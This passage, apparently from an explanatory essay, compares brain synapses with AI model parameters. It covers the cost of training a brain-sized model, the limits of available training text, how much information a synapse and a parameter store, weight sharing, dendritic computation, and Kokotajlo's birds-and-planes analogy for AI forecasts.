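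The choice of rule changes the cost by a factor of nearly 7,000, far more than the uncertainty in the price of computing does. Finnveden assumed that a dollar bought 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 3.5 times as much as Li's figures imply, which lowers the last three costs to about $750 million, $85 billion and $5 trillion. Jones thought that governments, or companies made rich by AI, might eventually pay for a second thousandfold scale-up. That would allow a million times GPT-3's compute, but the Chinchilla rule requires nearly four million times as much as GPT-3 used.

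By this rule, a developer with $2.6 billion to spend would have done better to train a much smaller model than Fridman's. The best use of the same 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP is a model of about 1.2 trillion parameters trained on 24 trillion tokens. It would be about an eightieth the size of the 100-trillion-parameter model and, if the rule holds at this scale, would predict text better.

### Barak's estimates for 10 to 100 trillion parameters

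Three months after the Chinchilla paper, the computer scientist Boaz Barak asked in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022) what it would cost to reach human-level usefulness by scale alone. He guessed that models would need at least 10 to 100 trillion parameters. He mentioned the brain's 100 trillion synapses as one point of comparison but gave it little weight. He relied more on test scores, which tended to rise by a steady amount with each tenfold increase in size, and on how reliable a model would have to be to do a job.

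Barak reasoned that a model 100 times as large costs 10,000 times as much to train, because it needs 100 times as much computation per token and should be trained on 100 times as many tokens. Starting from $5 million for a model of about 100 billion parameters, he got $50 billion for 10 trillion parameters and $5 trillion for 100 trillion. The $5 trillion estimate is lower than $18 trillion mainly because he scaled up from GPT-3, which was trained on far fewer than 20 tokens per parameter. He thought a system costing more than $100 billion might never get built, and noted that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, had cost less than $5 billion.

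Barak also estimated the cost of running the model, which the other calculations leave out. A person speaks about 150 words a minute, or roughly 10,000 tokens an hour, and he estimated that a model with X trillion parameters could produce that many tokens for about $X. A model that replaced a worker would also have to produce the thoughts behind the words, and it might need to generate 10 to 100 attempts and pick the best, so he multiplied the cost by 10 to 100. A model with 10 trillion parameters would then cost $100 to $1,000 an hour, which he called tight, and one with 100 trillion would cost $1,000 to $10,000, which he called too much.

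These were 2022 prices, and Barak said that better hardware would lower them. He mainly argued that scale alone was an expensive route. He thought useful general AI was probably achievable but would take new ideas, including a way to train large models without the cost growing as the square of their size.

### Was there enough text?

The supply of text could have limited a 100-trillion-parameter model even if money did not. In 2020 the largest public collection was Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, which Brown and colleagues put at nearly a trillion words. Finnveden counted that as a little over a trillion tokens. Google had also scanned over 40 million books, which at 90,000 words each would add about 4 trillion words, and YouTube contained perhaps another trillion spoken words. Finnveden guessed that developers could get at least ten times as much text as Common Crawl held. Ten times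 would be about a third of the 34 trillion tokens that the 2020 scaling law implies for a brain-sized model.

Jones was also not worried about running out of text, because 130 million books would contain over 10 trillion words. That is about as much as a model trained with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would need under the rule Jones used.

Under the Chinchilla rule, a 100-trillion-parameter model would need 2,000 trillion tokens of training text. At 0.8 words per token, that is 1,600 trillion words, or about two books of 100,000 words from each of the world's 8 billion people. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, later updated with figures for 2024) estimates that the whole Common Crawl archive of 250 billion pages holds 130 trillion tokens. It puts all the web pages that search engines index at about 510 trillion tokens, though the true number could be anywhere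 from 130 to 2,100 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues thought that developers could train on only 10% to 40% of this text without hurting performance. They also assumed that training on the same text more than once could make the stock go up to five times as far. Together, these adjustments gave an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens, a fifth of what a 100-trillion-parameter model needs. By the Chinchilla rule, that would be enough for about 20 trillion parameters. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

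Other sources include the text on the whole web, including pages that search engines cannot reach, which Villalobos and colleagues put at 3,100 trillion tokens, and the world's online video, which they put at the equivalent of 1,350 trillion. Much of that text is private, and nobody knows how much a language model would learn from a token's worth of video. Developers can also have models write training text, and the essay *On AI scaling* suggests that this might stretch a dataset about fivefold. High-quality writing is much scarcer. The same essay estimates that the books in the Library of Congress and a century of research papers total about 18 trillion tokens, under 1% of the requirement.

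### How developers choose size and text now

Developers no longer treat 20 tokens per parameter as a target. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, which rises with model size. Many developers now train smaller models on far more text than the rule suggests. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 37 tokens per parameter. One commenter on *On AI scaling* took this to be the best ratio for Meta's data and budget.

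The same commenter's rule of thumb is that training with ten times as many tokens per parameter as is most efficient for training takes about twice as much compute to reach the same performance. The resulting model is less than half the size, so it also costs less than half as much to run. That is a good trade for a model with millions of users, and a reason not to build a brain-sized model even for a developer that could afford to train one.

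A mixture-of-experts model can have many more parameters without a matching rise in compute, because each token passes through only some of them. N in the formula is then the number of active parameters, not the total. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) treats the two counts as separate quantities in its scaling laws. The test models in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) have about 24 parameters in total for each active one. The largest has 434 billion parameters, of which 18 billion are active.

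This greatly reduces the compute needed to reach 100 trillion parameters. The commenter on *On AI scaling* sketched a model for 2028 with 110 trillion parameters, 3.5 trillion of them active, which would take 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP on a computer system costing $150 billion. That is about a twenty-fourth of the compute for a model that uses all of its 100 trillion parameters on every token. But the commenter expected such a model to need more text per active parameter, so the demand for text would be as high as before, at 2,500 trillion tokens, perhaps 80 trillion repeated 30 times.

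The commenter was unsure whether so many total parameters could work. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) lists a 2021 system, BaGuaLu, at 174 trillion parameters, so engineers had already handled a network of that size. But training one on thousands of trillions of tokens is a much larger task.

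## Does a synapse store as much as a parameter?

Lex Fridman's cost estimate counted one synapse as one parameter. Researchers can test whether the two store the same amount by comparing their capacity in bits. A component with N distinguishable states can store log₂ N bits, so one with eight states can store three. If a synapse stores more bits than a parameter, GPT-3 was further behind the brain than the counts of synapses and parameters suggest.

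### Distinguishable synapse sizes

Many synapses sit on spines, small knobs on the branches (dendrites) through which a neuron receives signals. Stronger synapses have larger spine heads, so researchers can estimate strength from head size in preserved tissue. Head sizes vary widely, and it is hard to tell how much of the variation is stored information and how much is chance.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, compared the pairs of synapses that one axon sometimes makes on the same dendrite. Both synapses in a pair have received the same spikes, and the receiving branch has been equally active at both. If experience sets a synapse's strength, the two should end up the same size, and any difference shows how imprecisely the brain sets strength.

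The team used electron microscope images to reconstruct a 6 × 6 × 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. The block contained 287 complete spines. Including pairs from two other rats, the team compared 17 pairs of spines that were on the same dendrite and connected to the same axon. The two spine heads in a pair typically differed in volume by about 12%. Synapses from one axon onto two different dendrites matched no better than random pairs.

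The largest head had 60 times the volume of the smallest. The researchers counted how many sizes fit into that range if an observer can tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time. Given the variation within pairs, each size has to be about 17% larger than the one before. The number of sizes is therefore log 60 / log 1.17, or about 26, which is 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

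This estimate rests on 17 pairs of synapses from one region of three rats' brains. A synapse that releases neurotransmitter on only one spike in ten would have to average over about 1,300 spikes to set its size as precisely as the estimate implies, which takes 22 minutes at one spike per second. A single spike can't convey the synapse's strength to the next cell nearly that precisely.

*Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (Samavat, Bartol and colleagues, 2024) revised the 2015 method, which depended heavily on the extremes of the range. Adding one very large spine from an older study raised that method's count from 26 sizes to 39. The new method sorts the spine heads by volume and groups those that differ by no more than a typical pair does, so gaps in the range add nothing to the count. It gives 24 sizes, or 25 with the very large spine. Each synapse would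 hold 4.59 bits if all 24 sizes were equally common, but some are more common than others, which lowers the figure to 4.1. This agrees with the 2015 result, but the support is limited because the team reanalysed the same block of tissue and used only its 10 pairs.

Studies of other tissue suggest that synapses store less. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* (Karbowski and Urban, 2023) estimates 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine from measurements in many mammals, including humans. Karbowski and Urban had no matched pairs, so they had to assume a value for the random fluctuation in spine size. Changing that value by half changes the estimate by up to 40%.

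Synapses in mouse visual cortex may store even less. According to *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, two synapses that join the same two cells tend to be both large or both small, but their finer differences in size do not match. By Bartol's reasoning, only the matching part records their shared history, so each synapse would store about one bit. But the two synapses need not be on the same dendrite, so their histories may have differed. The popular figure of 4.7 bits is near the top of the estimates for how much information a synapse's strength stores.

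### Bits per parameter

GPT-3's parameters take up 16 bits each, but a network does not need all that precision. Engineers routinely shrink trained models by rounding their parameters to 8 or even 4 bits, usually with a small loss of quality. A 4-bit parameter can take only 16 values. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which models rounded to fewer than 2 bits per parameter kept much of their usefulness.

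They also measured storage directly. They trained small GPT-2-style models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on strings of 64 tokens drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The researchers calculated how many bits it takes to write the strings down with and without the model's predictions, and counted the difference as memorised information.

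Adding strings increased the amount memorised until it levelled off at an amount proportional to the number of parameters. The fitted slope is 3.64 bits per parameter. The average over the individual models was 3.51 bits, with most between about 3 and 4. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only to 3.83, so most of the extra precision did not add storage. These measurements are a lower bound, since training may not find the most efficient way to store the strings. An earlier estimate by other researchers was about 2 bits.

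At 3.6 bits per parameter, GPT-3 could memorise 630 billion bits, or 79 gigabytes. This is an extrapolation, because GPT-3 is nearly 9,000 times larger than the biggest model in the random-string experiments.

The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter comes from Morris and colleagues, who measured what a whole network can reproduce, while the 4.7 bits per synapse comes from Bartol and colleagues, who counted the synaptic strengths that someone with a microscope could tell apart. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* makes this distinction for brains. An ideal observer could read every synapse, but a memory is useful only if the network can retrieve it through its own spikes. Nobody has measured how much a brain can retrieve this way. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) reports that there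 was no established theory for measuring this, and proposes one for simple memory networks.

If the two figures are comparable, a synapse's strength stores about 1.3 times as much information as a parameter, or about a quarter as much if it stores only one bit. Counting a synapse as equal to a parameter is a reasonable approximation if strength is all that a synapse stores.

### Wiring as information

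A synapse also stores information through which two neurons it connects. Within each block of GPT-3's parameters, every unit on one side connects to every unit on the other, and the designers fix this pattern before training. A parameter of zero amounts to no connection, so the parameters already include whatever the network learns about its wiring. The cortex, by contrast, has 20 billion neurons, which could form 4 × 10²⁰ ordered pairs, and its 150 trillion synapses connect at most one pair in 2.7 million. A count of synapses leaves out the information about which pairs are connected.

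The forum commenter who in 2022 expected brain-sized capacity only in the 2060s tried to include this choice. Naming one neuron out of 20 billion takes log₂(2 × 10¹⁰), or about 34 bits. The commenter added 16 bits for the strength, as much as a GPT-3 parameter takes up, for a total of 50 bits per synapse. The brain's storage divided by GPT-3's is then

(1.5 × 10¹⁴ × 50) / (1.75 × 10¹¹ × 16) ≈ 2,700,

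compared with about 860 when each synapse counts as one parameter. *Quantifying Resource Use in Computations* (2009) arrives at a similar 6 bytes, or 48 bits, per synapse in a count that includes the synapse's position on the receiving cell.

Both parts of the commenter's 50 bits look too high. Using the measured 4.7 bits for strength instead of 16 lowers the ratio to about 2,100. The 34-bit address lists each neuron's connections in a particular order, but the order doesn't affect the wiring. For a neuron with 7,000 synapses, ignoring the order saves about 11 bits per synapse and leaves 23. Neurons also connect mostly to others nearby, which further reduces the bits needed. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, drawing on two anatomical studies, puts wiring and strength together at only 5 to 10 bits.

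Wiring can store what a person has learned only if learning changes it, and adult brains do rewire. *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference* cites measurements in rodents showing that up to 15% of spines turn over each day in sensory cortex and 5% in motor cortex. But a spine that vanishes within days cannot hold a memory for years, and Karbowski and Urban note that the large spines are the ones that last for months or longer.

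### What a spine's size does not show

A synapse may also respond more strongly or more weakly for a while after several spikes in quick succession. *Interactions between long- and short-term synaptic plasticity* reports that when a model neuron's synapses lacked these changes and had fixed strengths, sending more spikes through each one did not increase the number of patterns the neuron could learn, because the same strength applied to every spike. A synapse that changes from spike to spike can respond differently to the first spike and the tenth, and describing how it changes takes additional numbers.

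Some theories also give synapses slower internal states. *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (2017) explains why. In models from the 1980s, the number of memories grew in proportion to network size. Once theorists put realistic limits on synaptic strength, new memories overwrote old ones and capacity grew only with the logarithm of size. The "cascade" model addresses this problem by giving each synapse hidden states that make its strength easier or harder to change, so the network can learn quickly and still forget slowly. Two spines of the same size could therefore be in different states.

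Samavat and colleagues treat their result as a lower bound on what a synapse stores because it leaves out biochemical changes. But the theory suggests that a network may be able to use much less than its synapses could hold. Without the hidden states, most of the bits in a large network would go unused.

### How much storage does a brain use?

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, compare how much information the brain could store with how much it receives through genes and experience. At 5 bits each, 100 trillion synapses could hold 500 trillion bits, or roughly 50 terabytes. The genome has 3 billion bases at 2 bits each, or 0.8 gigabytes. To estimate what experience adds, Zheng and Meister collected measurements of how quickly people take in information and act on it. A fast typist, for example, types 10 characters a second, and English text carries about one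 bit per character because so much of it is predictable. Memorising digits, solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded and playing computer games gave similar rates, around 10 bits per second. At that rate, a person who lived for 100 years and never slept would take in under 4 gigabytes. Genes and experience together come to about 5 gigabytes, a ten-thousandth of what the synapses could hold.

An older estimate, by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, is lower still. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes how Landauer reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music and were tested minutes to days later. Landauer compared their scores with those of people who had not seen or heard the material, and concluded that people retained about 2 bits per second, whatever the material. Over a lifetime that adds up to a little more than a billion bits.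 GPT-3's 630 billion bits would be about 600 times as much, and about 17 times Zheng and Meister's total. This could help explain why language models remember many more facts than any person does.

These estimates could be too low if people learn a lot without noticing. The rate of 10 bits per second covers what people can report or act on, and Landauer's total omits skills such as riding a bicycle. The senses take in about a billion bits per second. If the brain kept even a ten-thousandth of that, it would store about 300 trillion bits in a century, more than half of what its synapses could hold.

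Zheng and Meister know of no convincing mechanism for so much unconscious learning. In one example they discuss, growing up surrounded by vertical stripes reorganised part of kittens' visual cortex. The kittens saw only about 40 of the 180 degrees of possible orientations, and learning that takes log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. So widespread changes in the brain can reflect very little information. But the kittens learned one simple fact about their surroundings, and learning to walk or to recognise hundreds of faces surely takes much more information.

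If the brain does have this much unused capacity, one reason may be that many synapses are poorly trained. GPT-3's training program worked out a correction for every parameter from the error in the final prediction, whereas a synapse probably has to rely on signals that reach it locally. Other synapses may be redundant. Each of Bartol's matched pairs, for instance, has two synapses but stores only one strength. However, *Parallel synapses with transmission nonlinearities enhance neuronal classification capacity* finds that several synapses between the same two cells can let a model neuron learn substantially more patterns. Zheng and Meister also see little sign that the brain keeps spare copies of its neurons, since a small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a blind patch. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* divides its estimate by ten to allow for redundancy,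 which leaves about one bit per synapse.

Children's brains also show that more synapses do not mean more knowledge. Young children have more synapses than adults and lose many of them as they grow up, while learning a great deal. The loss can itself store a little information, because experience influences which synapses survive. If a brain kept half of its synapses, the choice of which half would store at most two bits per surviving synapse, compared with the 34 bits in the forum estimate. Gwern proposed in 2026 that brains are heavily overparameterised, with far more synapses than they need.

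### The ratios compared

The table uses 150 trillion synapses, as the forum commenter did. With 100 trillion, every ratio that depends on the number of synapses would be a third lower.

| What counts as the brain's storage | Bits per synapse | Bits per parameter | Brain's storage relative to GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each synapse equals one parameter | same | same | 860 times |
| Wiring and strength, less redundancy | 1 | 3.6 | 240 times |
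| Strength, against the 16 bits a parameter takes up | 4.7 | 16 | 250 times |
| Strength, against what models memorise | 4.7 | 3.6 | 1,100 times |
| Wiring and strength, anatomical estimate | 5–10 | 3.6 | 1,200–2,400 times |
| Forum estimate | 50 | 16 | 2,700 times |
| Measured strength plus 34-bit address | 39 | 3.6 | 9,300 times |
| Genes plus a lifetime's intake (Zheng and Meister) | – | 3.6 | 1/17 |
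| Lifetime memory (Landauer) | – | 3.6 | 1/600 |

The estimates that start from synapses differ by a factor of almost 40, but this difference, like the uncertainty in the synapse count, matters little to a forecast. Even the most generous allowance for wiring raises the ratio of the brain to GPT-3 from 860 to 9,300, which is only half the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 on a logarithmic scale.

The estimates of how much people actually remember are a more serious problem for the argument. If they are even roughly right, GPT-3 already had more room for knowledge than a person uses. In that case, something other than a lack of storage kept it from matching people in 2020, and the extra storage in 100 trillion parameters would not by itself fix that.

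## Does a synapse do the same work as a parameter?

A synapse and a parameter both store information, and on the simplest account they also process signals in the same way, by scaling them. But a network can use one parameter in many places, which a brain apparently can't do with a synapse, and a neuron does more with its inputs than add them up.

### One parameter, many connections

An image network can have far fewer parameters than connections. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes LeNet-5, a network that reads handwritten characters from images of 32 × 32 points. Its first layer has six filters, each of which responds to a simple pattern such as a stroke at a certain angle. A filter has 25 weights and a bias, and the network applies it to a patch of 5 × 5 points, then moves it one point at a time to cover all 28 × 28 =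 784 positions. The layer therefore has 6 × 26 = 156 parameters but 156 × 784 = 122,304 connections, according to a tutorial from Towards AI. Using the same weights at every position is called weight sharing, and LeCun (1989) had already pointed out that it greatly reduces the number of free parameters.

A brain doing the same job as a convolutional layer would need a separate synapse for each connection. A neuron in the early visual cortex receives signals from one patch of the visual field, so detecting the same stroke in another patch takes another neuron with its own synapses. For the two neurons to act as one filter, their synapses would have to hold identical values and keep them identical as they learned. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018) finds no empirical support for such precise sharing in biology, and according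 to *Score Broadcast and Decorrelation* (2026), nobody knows a mechanism that could carry the values between distant synapses. Comparing the brain's 100 trillion synapses with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters therefore compares a count of connections with a count of parameters, and in LeNet-5's first layer the two counts differ by a factor of 784.

Weights that aren't shared also have to be trained separately, which can take more examples. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, analysed simplified models of two networks. One shared weights across P positions, and the other had separate weights at each position, and so P times as many parameters. When the inputs at different positions were unrelated, the second network followed the same learning path but needed exactly P times as many examples. When the inputs resembled one another,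 as neighbouring parts of a photograph do, sharing weights gave a smaller advantage. In that case, with well-tuned training, the network with separate weights was ahead early on, but the one with shared weights later overtook it.

Brains may get some of the benefit of weight sharing in other ways. Ott, Linstead and colleagues found in *Learning in the Machine* (2019) that image networks without weight sharing matched standard ones when the training images appeared in shifted positions, as objects do in a video. The separate weights became similar without any rule forcing them to. In *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks* (2021), a sleep-like phase between periods of learning makes the weights of neurons within a group more similar, and the networks perform about as well as those with true sharing.

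If the visual cortex works like this, many of its synapses are near-copies of one another and together store much less distinct information than their number suggests. A network with weight sharing could then match the visual cortex with far fewer parameters than the cortex has synapses.

### GPT-3 reading a full input

GPT-3 also shares weights, across tokens instead of patches of an image. It applies the same 175 billion parameters to the first token of its input, to the second, and to every other token up to the 2,048th, the most it can read at once. A full input therefore takes

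175 × 10⁹ × 2,048 ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁴

uses of a parameter. If an engineer rebuilt GPT-3 with a separate connection for each of these uses, it would have 358 trillion connections. That is more than three times the popular figure for the brain's synapses, and more than the 180 to 320 trillion that AI Impacts' method gives for the whole brain. An input of 571 tokens, about a page of text, is enough to reach 100 trillion. Counted this way, GPT-3 was already larger than the brain in 2020.

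The usual reply is that tokens resemble moments in time. People read one word after another, using the same synapses for each. If the brain's reuse over time doesn't count towards its size, GPT-3's reuse across tokens shouldn't either. If both are counted, the brain's total is larger again. At 250 words a minute, a person takes about six and a half minutes to read 2,048 tokens. Carlsmith assumes in his report that an average synapse carries between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second, so 100 trillion synapses would carry roughly 4 × 10¹⁵ to 4 × 10¹⁶ spikes in that time, about 10 to 100 times as many as GPT-3's uses of its parameters.

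The reply is mostly right about text, which people take in sequentially, but the parallel is imperfect. GPT-3 keeps separate intermediate results for every token it has read, and each layer can draw on all of them when it processes a new token. A brain has no known way to keep a separate copy of its state for each earlier word. To the extent that it remembers those words, it must do so through continuing activity or changes in its synapses, so some synapses may do work that GPT-3 does with stored results.

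The reply doesn't apply to images. The eye takes in all the patches of a scene at once, so the brain can't reuse one set of synapses for them, except by moving the eyes. For vision, the synapse count therefore overstates how many parameters a network would need. For reading, using each parameter once per token is comparable to using each synapse once per moment, so the original ratio of 1/571 is more reasonable than the reversed one.

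### What happens inside a neuron

An artificial unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a fixed rule. A real neuron's dendrites can do some computing before their signals reach the cell body. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, some dendrites in the human cortex produce an electrical spike when either of two groups of inputs is active, but not when both are. An ordinary artificial unit can't do this, because a weighted sum that is high for each input alone is even higher for both together. A network of three units can do it with nine parameters.

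Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how large an artificial network has to be to reproduce the output of a whole neuron. They used a detailed computer simulation of a rat pyramidal cell, one of the main types of neuron in the cortex. They sent random spikes to the simulated cell's synapses and recorded the cell's voltage and output spikes every millisecond. Then they trained artificial networks to predict the cell's output from its input.

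The researchers first tried the method on a textbook neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. One artificial unit reproduced it. The detailed cell model was much harder to match. Ordinary networks, in which every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, never matched it well, whatever their width or depth. A network that applies the same filters at successive moments succeeded with seven layers of 128 channels each. It accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage and predicted its spikes accurately. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that five to eight layers are needed, and Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) reports that most of these networks had about 1,000 artificial units.

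Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptor, which passes more current when the voltage around it is already raised. This makes a synapse's effect depend on whether its neighbours are active. When the team removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with a single layer of 128 units between input and output was enough.

The successful network used about 10 million parameters to imitate a cell with 1,278 inputs, or about 7,800 parameters per synapse. If every synapse in the brain needed that many, a brain-sized model would have 780,000 trillion parameters instead of 100 trillion, and GPT-3 would be about one four-millionth of that size.

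But this is a poor estimate of how many parameters a synapse is worth. Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound, because their training might have missed a much smaller one. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes such a network, an artificial neuron with a few internal memories that fade at different speeds, as electrical and chemical signals do in a real cell. It predicted the same simulated cell's spikes about as well with roughly 53,000 parameters. A version that first adds up neighbouring synapses, as dendritic branches do, needed only 8,000, or about six per synapse.

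Most of the weights in a network that imitates a neuron are not parameters the neuron would have to learn. Beniaguev and colleagues propose that learning in the brain changes only the network's first layer, which corresponds to the synapses. The deeper layers describe how the cell itself works, and their weights stay fixed. In a simulation, all cells of the same type could share one copy of those layers, so the number of values that differ from cell to cell would still be about one per synapse.

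Imitating a neuron may also be much harder than doing its job. In a forum discussion of the result, one commenter compared a neuron to a transistor, which takes three equations with 22 parameters to describe but only has to switch on and off in a computer. Another commenter said nobody had run the test in reverse by asking how many simulated neurons it takes to imitate one artificial unit. If that number were also large, the first result would mean only that neurons and artificial units are different. The commenter added that a network imitating many neurons together might need to be smaller per neuron.

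The error could also run in the other direction, because real neurons may be more complicated than the simulation. Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist, told Quanta Magazine that the study compares one model with another. Researchers can't yet record everything that goes into and comes out of a real neuron.

### Do elaborate neurons need fewer parameters?

A more direct test gives simple and elaborate units the same number of parameters and the same task. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, did this by replacing the units of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with branched ones. Each branch sums its own inputs and applies its own rule, and the unit then sums the branches. A layer of 8 ordinary units with 8 inputs has 64 weights, and so does a layer of 4 branched units with 4 inputs and 4 branches each.

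Branched and ordinary networks with the same number of weights were about equally accurate, as long as the branched ones had at least a quarter as many units. This held when the team removed 85% of the weights. Branching can save energy, because a network with fewer units moves fewer numbers between layers, and moving data uses far more energy than arithmetic does. That could be a reason for brains to have branched neurons even if branches don't help them learn more.

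Other studies find that dendrites help. *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (Chavlis and Poirazi, 2024) reported that networks with dendrite-like structure beat ordinary ones on several image tasks with significantly fewer parameters. The ResNet study, which Poirazi also worked on, suggests that much of this gain came from sparse wiring, in which each branch receives only some of the inputs, rather than from the extra computation in the branches. *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (2026) compares dendritic networks with ordinary sparse ones under the same limit of about 1.4 million parameters. The dendritic network was more accurate, but only by 0.74 percentage points.

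The best level of neuron complexity may depend on how many parameters a network has. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) trained networks to predict the next character of Wikipedia text, dividing a fixed number of parameters between more neurons and more complex ones. Neurons of intermediate complexity did best. With four times as many parameters, the best design moved from 512 neurons with 15 internal memories each to 1,024 neurons with 25. This suggests that the very simple units in models like GPT-3 may not be the best use of parameters. All of these networks are tiny compared with GPT-3, but none of the results suggests that one learned value in a complex neuron is worth hundreds of ordinary parameters.

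### Birds and planes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo argues that even if the brain does rely on complicated processes that artificial networks lack, this would be almost no evidence that powerful AI is far away. He imagines an optimist who says that the largest network is a thousandth the size of the brain and growing fast. A sceptic answers that brains learn differently and that much of their computation may happen inside cells. Kokotajlo then sets the same conversation in the late 1800s, with birds in place of brains. Birds flap their wings, and people didn't understand how they steered or how they soared for hours without flapping. Engineers still built aeroplanes, using fixed wings and propellers.

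According to Kokotajlo, the timing of powered flight depended mainly on how much power engines could deliver for their weight. A research assistant collected figures for historical engines, which showed that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Kokotajlo proposes that network size and training time play the same role for AI.

Even if a simple network ten times the size of the brain could do everything a person does, evolution would still have produced the brain that people have. A brain ten times as large would use ten times the energy and make birth even harder, so evolution favored better wiring instead. A longer childhood would allow more training but also more chances to die before having children. Natural selection also acts on millions of individuals over millions of generations, so it can produce intricate designs with little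 extra difficulty. Some of the brain's complexity may not even add ability, but instead make people want things that help them reproduce.

Kokotajlo concludes that listing features that brains have and networks lack proves very little. Such an objection counts against an early date for transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) only if it shows that such AI needs the feature and that engineers would not find a way to provide it soon after networks reach the necessary size. Current evidence doesn't show that transformative AI needs computation inside neurons, since ordinary units do nearly as well with the same number of parameters.

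Learning from little data is a stronger candidate, and Kokotajlo sketches the case for it. A person who read without a break for 80 years would get through about 10 billion words, while GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. An AI that runs a company or leads an army can't make billions of mistakes first, and the world would change while it was learning. Researchers have also tried for decades to make networks learn as efficiently as people. Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but is not persuaded, partly because somebody in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines needed to be as energy-efficient as birds.

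One researcher who discussed the essay with Kokotajlo agreed that the brain's complexity proves little but still expected machines to need much more data than people. People are born with some knowledge from evolution, and the scaling laws gave the researcher no reason to expect networks to catch up. A network that needs more data also needs more computation to train, so a brain-sized network trained for a human lifetime could still be far from human ability.

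The analogy is also a single case, and Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence. In the essay, he does not defend his choice of size and training time as the variables that matter. Choosing the right variable for flight is easy now because people know how planes work. The argument answers objections better than it supports a particular forecast. If a simple design might have to be ten times the size of the brain to match it, 100 trillion parameters has no special importance as a target.

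### Which part of the brain?

GPT-3 processes only text, whereas a brain also sees, hears and controls a body, so a fairer comparison might use only the part of the brain that handles language. Neuron counts are a poor guide to how much of the brain each task takes up, because most neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have few synapses each. A machine-learning blogger who worked through the brain region by region in 2022 estimated that the cerebellum has 500 billion to 1 trillion synapses, about as many as one large region of the cortex.

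The blogger assumed that each of the cortex's 16 billion neurons has 1,000 synapses, which makes 16 trillion, and estimated the whole brain at 10 to 30 trillion. For language, the post counts Broca's area and Wernicke's area, which together take up 3 of the roughly 50 areas on a standard map of the cortex, or 6%. It estimates that they have 400 to 700 million neurons and therefore 400 to 700 billion synapses, only two to four times GPT-3's parameter count. Google's PaLM, a 2022 language model with 540 billion parameters, falls within that range. The blogger concluded that language models were already at human level for their size, to within about a factor of ten.

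This estimate depends heavily on the figure of 1,000 synapses per neuron. The blogger chose the low end of a range from 1,000 to 10,000 because some types of neuron have fewer synapses than others, but the usual average of 7,000 seems to account for this already. If the neocortex has 150 trillion synapses and language takes up 6% of them, the language areas have 9 trillion, about 50 times GPT-3's parameter count. A 50-fold increase would be smaller than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The 6% is also rough, because it treats all the areas on the map as equal in size.

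The same method gives very different ratios for vision and hearing. Vision takes up about 30% of the cortex, or 3 to 5 trillion synapses by the post's estimate. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, has about 900 million parameters, several thousand times fewer. The post's estimate for hearing is 700 billion to 1 trillion synapses, several hundred times the number of parameters in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which transcribes speech nearly as well as people do. Image networks reuse their filters across the picture (weight sharing), which explains part of the difference. The brain also does much more with sight and sound than these models do, such as following moving scenes and locating noises. Even so, one synapse per parameter seems about right for language but can be wrong by a factor of hundreds or thousands elsewhere.

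In a later forum debate, one commenter argued that GPT-3 corresponds only to the brain's language areas. On this view, enlarging GPT-3 to the size of the whole brain would be like enlarging only a person's language areas, and would not produce general intelligence. The commenter cited studies in which the internal activity of language models predicted the brain activity of people hearing or reading the same words. In one, later layers of GPT-2 matched later activity in the language areas. The commenter thought that the brain performs the same computation with a larger, sparser network that learns from perhaps a hundredth as much text.

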